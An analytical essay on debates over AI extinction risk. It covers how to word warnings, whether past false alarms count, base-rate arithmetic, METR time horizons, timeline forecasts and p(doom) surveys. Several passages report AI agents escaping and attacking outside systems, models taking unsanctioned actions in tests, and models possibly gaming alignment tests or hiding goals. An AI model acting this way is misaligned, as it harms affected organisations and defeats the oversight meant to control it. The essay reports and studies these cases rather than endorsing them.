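Narayanan and Kapoor think that fearing a superintelligence and seeing AI as a normal technology lead to conflicting policies. Someone who fears a superintelligence will want a few closely watched companies to control AI. If AI is a normal technology, that concentration makes things worse, because it increases inequality and leaves many products with the same weaknesses. Making powerful models widely available reduces those problems but would make a superintelligence harder to control.

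They also don't think that governments can settle the matter by estimating the probability of each outcome. An insurer can price car accidents from many similar past cases, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has no such cases or rules to work from. Experts' estimates are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more.

They recommend resilience instead, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. If a criminal uses AI to write a fraudulent email, the model cannot distinguish the request from one for marketing, so a filter in the recipient's email system is a better defence than a rule inside the model. Many of their proposals are "no regret" policies, which help in any future. These include early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts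 in government.

One group of their proposals does carry a risk. They cautiously favour releasing open models, while admitting that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change policy, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

In May 2026 the two researchers replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the economy but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government powers. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. It calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not causing the harm, and bypasses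 normal lawmaking. American governments once tried to restrict encryption software in this way but later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Openly available models were only months behind the best ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor argued that restrictions could provide only a few months' delay. They said governments should use any delay to protect hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They admitted that the American government is bad at work that needs many agencies to cooperate. That is a serious problem for their plan, though a worldwide halt to AI would require even more cooperation.

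In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their view holds unless there is some "discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. Two months later Amodei wrote that this process was starting across the industry. Narayanan could answer that hospitals and factories will still adopt the results slowly, which is a good reply about jobs but a weaker one about dangers that arise inside a laboratory. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, rejects even the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

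### AlgorithmWatch on superintelligence

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) state AlgorithmWatch's position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously, including those from very powerful systems, but refuse to organise policy around superintelligence. They mainly criticise longtermism, on three grounds.

The first objection is that people treat superintelligence as inevitable, so the public discusses how to align it and never whether anyone should build it. Loi and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's TIME article as a pessimistic example, but it is a poor choice because it demands a worldwide halt, which assumes that people can decide not to build superintelligence. The objection better fits Amodei, who wrote in January that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor.

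The second objection from Loi and colleagues is that the estimates are falsely precise, since, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, they are only opinions. Multiplying even a 1% probability by a nearly infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs every present concern. The third objection is that such sums look neutral but leave out whatever is hard to count, such as dignity and justice. They may also be biased towards dangers with short, simple causes. Loi and colleagues suggest another route to disaster, in which violations of human rights weaken democracies, the weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with existential threats. They accept that showing this bias would take further research.

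The point about future people does not apply to every warning of extinction. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade implies over 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. The objection that the 10% is only an opinion still applies.

AlgorithmWatch would start with systems already in use. It develops methods for assessing their effect on fundamental rights, and has investigated chatbots' false information about regional elections and discrimination by algorithms. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues for similar priorities on the grounds that researchers have limited resources and other harms are more urgent than existential risks.

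### Where these writers disagree

| | How large is the danger? | Do percentages help? | What should come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Serious and close, though the right choices can make it very small | He has given one | Outside evaluators and a slower pace |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Catastrophic misalignment is speculative and may be impossible | No | Resilience |
| Loi and colleagues | Long-term risks are real, but they give no estimate | No, they mislead | Accountability for existing systems |

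These writers agree that people should not present disaster as certain, that they should admit how little they know, and that governments should begin with measures that would be useful even if the worst forecasts are wrong. They agree on little else. For example, Amodei considers export controls on chips a model of simple regulation, while Narayanan and Kapoor think these controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

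### One warning in two wordings

Amodei's September essay contains a warning specific enough to rewrite. He feared that a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months by means of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Neither of the following versions is a quotation. The first stays close to what Amodei wrote:

> This summer a group of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. They did little damage. If AI keeps improving this fast and companies do not correct this behaviour, a similar group could seize the internet in 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Later systems could do worse. Companies should slow down and let outsiders check their work.

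The second expresses the same fear as a prediction of doom:

> AI agents have already broken out and attacked us. Within a year they will control the internet, and then nobody will be able to stop them. If the companies carry on, we are all going to die. Shut them down now.

| | Sober wording | Doom wording |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened | An attack that did little damage | An attack, with no mention of its size |
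| Conditions | Rapid progress continues and the fault remains | The companies carry on |
| Timing | 6 to 12 months for the internet | A year for the internet, no date for the deaths |
| Worst outcome | "Worse" than a very expensive attack | Everyone dies |
| Probability | None given | None given, but it sounds certain |
| Demand | Slow down and allow checks | Shut down |

Readers of the sober version learn what the fear is based on and what would reduce it. If they think companies will correct the fault, they can see why the forecast might be wrong. The doom version omits this but includes the worst outcome. The sober version's damage figure, hundreds of billions of dollars, is roughly the cost of a few major hurricanes, so its readers might reasonably conclude that the danger is financial.

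In 2025, Amodei put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 25%, according to Axios. The sober version could add that figure at the end and say that the outcomes he fears include human extinction. It would then contain more information than either version above, without predicting doom.

### When moderate wording misleads

People who warn of extinction reply that moderate speakers often believe the danger is much worse than they say. Soares makes this argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). At a dinner with an elected official, Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could begin in as little as three years.

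Soares also advised the drafters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, to say openly that AI threatened human extinction. They did not, and politicians discussed AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. Soares thinks people sense something "fishy" when a person who fears extinction asks for annual reports. One of the drafters concluded instead that an even milder bill might have passed. Soares admits the outcome fits both explanations.

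As evidence that bluntness works, Soares describes asking seven national security professionals to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. This shows that some serious people will accept a blunt message. But most of the elected officials and AI workers the authors approached declined to comment, so the endorsements are weak evidence of how such a message fares in politics.

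Mowshowitz (2026), in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, similarly complains that Amodei's January essay classes the possible destruction of humanity under "autonomy risks", a phrase that lacks the force of "AIs take over". Mowshowitz also disputes that alarmists caused the backlash, and blames a campaign by economic interests. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a third explanation, that although some opponents of SB 1047 were companies protecting themselves, many scholars opposed it because they found its justification unconvincing and thought the government was exceeding its authority. None of these writers measured how much each cause contributed.

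The reply is correct when a statement would leave listeners with a much lower estimate of the danger than the speaker's own. It applies to Amodei's statement in January that "our odds are good". Few readers would guess from this that he had recently put the chance of disaster at one in four, though three to one in humanity's favour may count as good odds.

His later claim that the right choices can make the risks very small is consistent with an estimate of 25%, but it omits how likely people are to make the wrong choices. If good choices would reduce the risk to 2% and bad ones would raise it to 50%, an overall estimate of 25% implies almost an even chance that people will choose badly.

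The reply does not apply to Narayanan and Kapoor or to AlgorithmWatch, who use moderate language because they hold moderate views or distrust the estimates. Their wording can still mislead in other ways. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI, which few people would call normal.

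Soares's standard also rules out exaggeration. Someone who believes there is a 25% chance of catastrophe misstates that belief by announcing that everyone will die, just as much as by mentioning only Iran. The standard does not require an alarming tone. Soares explains in a footnote that "cowardice" refers to what people say, not their tone, and he accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. A legislator who fears extinction can therefore honestly propose annual safety reports if they also say that they fear extinction and that the reports are only as much as they think they can get passed.

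## Do earlier false alarms count against this one?

Sceptics often point out that earlier generations wrongly expected other technologies to end civilisation. This objection appeals partly because people can make it without knowing anything about neural networks. Its strength depends on which past alarms one counts, and how.

### The record of predicted doom

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, makes the fullest case that earlier false alarms count against this one in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He dates popular fear of technological doom to the years after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war, mainly by air forces. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people. Landau-Taylor puts the toll of the Thirty Years' War,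 fought with pikes and muskets, at about the same share. Within roughly a decade of the Second World War's end, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more inhabitants than before it.

Nuclear weapons then became the main fear. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) cites a 1951 forecast by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In the paper's version, human life would end before 2000 unless a single government took control of all major weapons. Russell's article also allowed for a third outcome, a return to barbarism after most people had died, but none of the three happened.

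In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth* warned that industry would exhaust its raw materials and poison the planet. The world's population has more than doubled since Ehrlich wrote, and Landau-Taylor notes that food, metals and fuels are far more plentiful now.

Landau-Taylor finds the same sequence in each case. Scholars describe an extreme possibility, usually with sound logic. Some of them then vividly predict disaster within a decade or two, using weaker assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the prediction without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, although nobody has refuted the original case. He thinks the mistake is jumping from "possible in principle" to "soon", and that people who warn about AI are making it again.

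This is a better argument than the one Scott Alexander criticizes on Astral Codex Ten, that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. Alexander replies that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, and that a hand-picked example proves almost nothing. He admits that his own side argues the same way when it cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Landau-Taylor's cases are much closer to AI than coffee is, in the size of the predicted harm and in how the fear spread, but he also chose them knowing how they had ended.

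### How a technology panic runs its course

A technology panic is a burst of public fear about a new technology, out of proportion to the harm the technology does. Grady and Castro (2023) divide such panics into four stages in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know the technology, and alarmists start to warn of imaginary harms. In "Rising Panic", threatened industries, politicians and journalists spread the fear until only the most outrageous claims get attention. "Deflating Fears" begins when the public uses the technology and sees its benefits. In "Moving On", people ridicule the old fears and the alarmists turn to something newer.

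Grady and Castro's examples are printed books, recorded sound and film. American newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides and jazz for murder, and in 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. None of these fears was about extinction, and at least one was partly right. Sound films put thousands of cinema musicians out of work within a few years, although Grady and Castro treat musicians' worries about their jobs as unfounded.

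Weiss-Blatt and colleagues apply the model to AI. They define a "technopanic" as an intense response to a new technology, and they say the label does not imply that the technology is harmless. In the ordinary sense, though, a panic is a fear that exceeds the danger, so nobody can know that a fear is a panic without knowing how large the danger is. Calling the alarm about AI a panic therefore adds no evidence against it.

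The third stage depends on familiarity. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people who have personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes how fears for privacy faded as people got used to portable cameras and later devices, and suggests that some current worries about AI may fade too. Listening to jazz is a sensible way to find out that it does no harm, but using a chatbot for a year teaches people very little about what a superintelligence would do.

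The model has also done poorly as a forecast. In May 2024, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues expected AI doomsaying to lose its dominance. In *2024*, Techdirt's review of that year, Weiss-Blatt reported that the panic had peaked and fallen. A much larger alarm followed in September 2026, after the public had used ChatGPT for nearly four years. Because the model sets no time limit for any stage, a supporter can say that the real peak had not yet arrived, and no course of events could count against the model.

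In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben proposes a different cycle to explain why worries about children and new media keep coming back. First, a society becomes alarmed. In 1941, for example, the paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Next, politicians gain credit by showing concern and pass the problem to scientists. The scientists have no theory from earlier technologies to build on, so they start again with the same basic questions. Their evidence arrives too late to guide policy, and the cycle restarts when a newer technology attracts attention.

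Orben argues that the fear of radio faded because people moved on to worrying about something else, not because research settled it. Landau-Taylor says much the same about fears of apocalypse. If they are right, the end of an alarm is weak evidence that the alarm was false. Orben also writes that the invention of truly harmful technologies is "just a matter of time", and warns that by the time a harm is obvious, a technology may be too entrenched for anyone to control.

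### What twenty false alarms imply

Suppose a critic lists 20 predictions that some technology would destroy civilisation, all of them wrong. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance that the next one will be right. It assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before we see any results. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no correct predictions out of 20, this gives 1/22, or about 4.5%.

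That figure would be alarming as a chance of human extinction, but it depends heavily on which alarms the critic counts. A list of five false alarms gives 14%. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, most of them religious, and 200 failures give 0.5%. With no cases, the rule gives 50%, which hardly anyone would accept as the starting probability that a new technology will end the world. Twenty failures are also a small sample. If one alarm in ten were correct, 20 in a row would still be false about 12% of the time.

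Laplace's rule leaves out the technologies that nobody was alarmed about. To include them, suppose that 2% of major new technologies could destroy civilisation, and that people raise an alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 20 are dangerous and cause 18 alarms, while 980 are harmless and cause 294. Of the 312 alarms, 18 are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of danger from 2% to about 5.8%.

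These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The table shows how the answer changes with them.

| Share of technologies that are dangerous | Alarms about dangerous ones | Alarms about harmless ones | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 30% | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 30% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 2% | 90% | 80% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |

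The last two rows show why a list of false alarms should come with the total number of harmless technologies. If 20 of 25 harmless technologies had set off false alarms, the rate would be 80% and the next alarm would be almost no evidence of danger, but if it were 20 of 2,000, the rate would be 1% and the next alarm would be a serious warning. Critics who list failed predictions rarely say how many inventions, such as the refrigerator or the contact lens, never led anyone to predict the end of civilisation.

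The rate of false alarms also depends on who raises them. Grady and Castro describe monks who copied books by hand and objected to printing, and a musicians' union that objected to records. Both groups stood to lose from the new technology, so they had a reason to object whether or not it was dangerous. Hinton and Hubinger helped to build the technology they warn about. Warnings from people who built a technology are probably less common when it is harmless, though AI companies may benefit from such warnings, which makes the difference smaller.

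A long history of false alarms can make a new warning worthless as evidence, as can a speaker's interest in the outcome. But neither is a reason to think catastrophe less likely than it seemed before the warning. If the warning is worthless, a reader should ignore it and look at the technology.

### Survivors see only false alarms

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Suppose the inhabitants of each of 1,000 planets hear 20 warnings of extinction. If each warning has a 10% chance of being right, about 122 planets still have inhabitants at the end. If each has a 0.1% chance, about 980 do. The survivors have the same history of 20 false alarms in both cases.

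A record of survival has some value as evidence, although some people conclude that it has none. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, survivors may have some reason to think that their planet was one of the safer ones, though philosophers disagree about how strong that reason is.

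The survivorship problem also excuses fewer failed predictions than it seems to. The collapse of European civilisation and the famines that Ehrlich expected would both have left plenty of people to write about them, so those predictions count fully against the people who made them. Among the major fears on Landau-Taylor's list, the problem mainly affects the fear that nuclear war would kill everyone, for example through "cobalt bombs" designed to spread long-lasting fallout.

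### Disasters that people averted

A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, argued for years that the evidence did not justify strict controls. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production.

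Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues used a computer model in 2009 to calculate that, without controls on CFCs, about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. Nobody can check that figure directly, but CFC levels fell after the controls, and the ozone layer has begun to recover, as the theory predicted. People still disagree about how much the warning contributed to the controls, because DuPont expected to profit from selling substitutes. The expected harm was mostly skin cancer and damage to crops and ecosystems, and few scientists predicted human extinction.

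The year-2000 bug is harder to judge. Many computers stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy had prepared much less and had few problems. Defenders of the repairs replied that these countries relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made. The fault did cause harm in Sheffield, where a computer that had not been properly corrected gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome. The repairs probably prevented many failures of that kind, but there is little evidence that they prevented the collapse of society that some people had predicted.

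Landau-Taylor's own account includes averted harms. He lists pollution among the failed prophecies and credits the normal operation of industry with solving it. He also writes that most wealthy countries required cleaner technology in the 1970s, at considerable expense. Those laws followed years of public alarm about pollution.

Nuclear war may belong in this group too. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that since people have managed the risks of nuclear weapons so far, they are even more likely to manage a technology that is not a weapon. But the record includes some luck. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was false. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so nobody knows what one would do to civilisation.

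The estimate depends on how averted disasters are counted. Suppose that 5 of the 20 alarms were about real dangers that people removed. Civilisation didn't end after any of the 20, so Laplace's rule puts the chance that it ends after an alarm at 1/22, or 4.5%. A government deciding whether to act needs to know how often an alarm identifies a real danger. Five did, so the rule gives 6/22, or 27%.

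This defence is easy to abuse, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. The claim needs evidence that the danger was real and that people acted because of the warning. For Ehrlich's prediction, the evidence on the second point is weak. Before *The Population Bomb* appeared, plant breeders had already developed the high-yield wheat that helped to feed India.

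### Which past cases to compare

People estimate the probability of a new event by comparing it with a set of past cases, called a reference class. Landau-Taylor and Thelot compare the warnings about AI with earlier predictions of doom. Others compare AI with a new species. Hendrycks, whom Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote as an example of extreme rhetoric, warned that humans might end up "being supplanted as the earth's dominant species". Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, compared human extinction with that of the West African black rhinoceros.

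The two comparisons give very different answers. Almost no prediction that technology would end civilisation has come true. But of the several human species alive 100,000 years ago, only ours is left. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe, although a changing climate and their small population may have contributed.

Each side can also settle the question by how it defines its class. If the class is "failed prophecies" or "displaced species", every member has the same outcome by definition. Fairer classes would be all predictions of technological disaster, including the correct ones, and all meetings between a more capable species and a less capable one. The second class would include rats and crows, which have done well alongside people, and chickens, which have done well at least in numbers.

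A person who is unsure which class fits can give weight to both. Suppose they consider the predictions of doom nine times as relevant as the species, and put the chance of disaster at 1% based on the first class and 50% based on the second. The combined estimate is 5.9%, and 5 of those points come from the species, the class they consider much less relevant. Small disagreements about relevance can therefore affect the estimate more than a long list of failed predictions does.

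Past predictions show how prone people are to raise false alarms, which helps in judging how far to trust someone who predicts catastrophe. Displaced species are evidence of what can happen when one group becomes much more capable than another and the two compete. Natural selection made those species compete for food and land, whereas developers try to train AI systems to be useful to people. Whether the comparison with species holds depends on whether that training works, which past false alarms can't show.

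### Learning from the old mistakes

The failed predictions are more useful as examples of particular mistakes than as a tally. Baldwin overestimated what bombers could do and underestimated how much damage a society could survive. Ehrlich underestimated how fast food production could grow. Russell thought only three futures were likely and left out the one that happened, in which rival states kept their weapons and did not use them. Ehrlich and Russell were also too confident about timing, as were some early forecasters of thinking machines.

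Readers can look for the same mistakes in warnings about AI. Alexander objects that MIRI's story of Sable leaves out a response people would probably make, since they would have years to study early failures. MIRI replies that this response would come too late against an opponent that can plan. Bombers and famines could not anticipate what people would do to stop them, so those dangers give limited guidance on this point.

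Confident predictions that technology would bring catastrophe by a given date have usually been wrong, so a reader should not accept a new one just because respected people repeat it. That record does not show that AI is safe. Landau-Taylor agrees that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. In April 2026 he judged that current technology did not seem especially close to destroying civilisation, but he wrote that before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked another company. Anyone who shared his view in April would need to reconsider it in light of those events, even though Baldwin's and Ehrlich's predictions were badly wrong.

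## Can a prediction of extinction be tested in advance?

Critics often say that a prediction of extinction from AI is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show it to be wrong. Karl Popper, the philosopher on whom Deutsch relies, held that a scientific theory must rule out something observable, and a prediction of extinction seems to rule out nothing. If a year passes without catastrophe, the person who made the prediction can say that nobody has built the dangerous machine yet. They can also treat bad behavior by AI systems as evidence for the prediction and say that systems that behave well may be hiding their aims. MIRI comes close to this position, since it expects many of the worst problems to appear only in systems capable enough to be dangerous.

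A deadline removes part of the difficulty. Hubinger's estimate covers the years to 2036, so people alive in 2037 will know that the extinction did not happen. They still won't know whether the estimate was reasonable, because a 10% chance of extinction is also a 90% chance of survival. Popper recognised that a single outcome cannot contradict a probability unless the probability is 0% or 100%. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction the way they check weather forecasts, which are made many times. Weather forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

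### What quiet years show

Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, with the same risk every year. If the yearly risk is *h*, then (1 − *h*)^10 = 0.9, so *h* is about 1.05%. The chance of surviving three years is 0.9^0.3, or about 97%. If AI posed no risk, it would be 100%. Surviving three years is therefore about 97% as likely if the forecast is right as if AI poses no risk, so it barely tests the forecast.

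The table applies the same calculation to bolder and milder claims. The last two columns assume a reader who starts out giving equal weight to the claim and to zero risk.

| Claimed risk over ten years | Risk each year | Chance of three quiet years | Belief in the claim after three quiet years | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 99.7% | 49.9% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 96.9% | 49.2% | 47.4% |
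| 50% | 6.7% | 81% | 45% | 33% |
| 90% | 21% | 50% | 33% | 9% |

Bold claims are much easier to test than cautious ones, provided they have a date. MIRI's figure of more than 90% has none.

The assumption of equal yearly risk also overstates how much three quiet years can show, because most people who give such figures expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's. If all of the 10% fell in the second half of the decade, three quiet years would be just as likely under the warning as under zero risk, so they wouldn't help decide between the two. Christiano's figures from September are easier to test, because a 15% risk within three years makes three quiet years only 85% as likely as they would be with no risk.

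### Predictions that can fail sooner

People who expect catastrophe also commit themselves to claims about what AI will do first, and some of those claims can fail within months.

The best-known measure of AI's abilities comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "time horizon", which is the time people typically need for tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. A model that completes half the tasks that take a skilled programmer an hour has a time horizon of one hour. METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

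That trend gave a testable prediction that the best models' time horizon would grow from about an hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026. In fact public models had reached up to 27 hours, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had added longer and harder tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the prediction was clearly too low.

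The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to show that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

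It is harder to tell whether the measure reflects ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also found weaknesses in the models' judgement. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. So the prediction of rapid progress has been very accurate for checkable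 work and less accurate for work that depends on judgement.

### Forecasts of when

Forecasts of timing have missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, and acknowledges that they did not.

The AI Futures Project has produced the most complete series of dated forecasts. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though each thought it more likely than not to come somewhat later. Kokotajlo later expected that late 2029 would bring an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved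 that date to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August.

In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large at less than 4%. All of them now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

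The forecasters deserve credit for publishing a figure precise enough to be badly wrong and then admitting that it was. But the new forecast depends heavily on one estimate, and that estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the lower end AI's share would be a factor of only about 1.2. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

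In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the estimate strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for Good's intelligence explosion. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel most of the benefit of extra labour, but the shortage could still slow progress later.

### Misbehaviour

Safety researchers predicted for years that capable systems would overstep their limits to finish a task. In 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during misconfigured tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). It also reported unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government test (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*). These cases and the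 escape of OpenAI's agents bear out the prediction.

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Time horizons double about every seven months | They doubled faster, on tasks with checkable answers |
| An eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 | Did not happen by then |
| AI speeds up research on AI | Borne out at Anthropic, though by how much is uncertain |
| An AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Open |
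| AI systems overstep their limits to finish tasks | Borne out, mainly in tests |
| AI systems hold lasting goals against their makers' wishes | Not shown |

A successful prediction supports the warning of extinction only to the extent that people who reject the warning expected a different result. The speed of progress counts against anyone who thought superhuman AI was generations away, but much less against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose case depends on people keeping control of AI and adopting it slowly. Evidence about whether AI systems have lasting goals would do more to settle the dispute, but it is the hardest to get because a system with such goals would have a reason to hide them.

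### Testing a claim that the risk is low

The same difficulty affects reassurances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It supported this with eight narrower claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. This helps critics, who can challenge the claims one at a time.

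In October, METR's best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

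A reassurance based on models' limited abilities weakens as models improve, and may soon be out of date if time horizons double in under four months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November and drew on much more private data, again agreed that the risk from the July models had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

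Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make safety claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on an alignment test only because training has taught it to game the test. A critic who rejects warnings of extinction as untestable should therefore be equally wary of a company's claim that the risk is low.

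### What a p(doom) figure means

A p(doom) figure measures how strongly a person believes that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who says 10% should be as confident of one as of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. The figure does not come from an experiment or from counting how many civilisations AI has destroyed.

One way to check whether people mean such figures is to ask them to bet. Someone who bet on extinction and won could not collect, so the doubter pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Ignoring interest, these terms favour Yudkowsky only if the chance of extinction by then is above 50%.

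Experts' estimates of the risk vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers it practically zero. Even large surveys produce inconsistent answers. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. A different group of respondents answered a question about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so either the wording influenced the answers or the groups differed by chance.

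### Why experts disagree

To survey the beliefs behind the numbers, Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning and received 111 replies, a response rate of 10%. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and only 9% were safety researchers. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people could switch off a badly behaved system and considered catastrophic risks overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own and might escape control.

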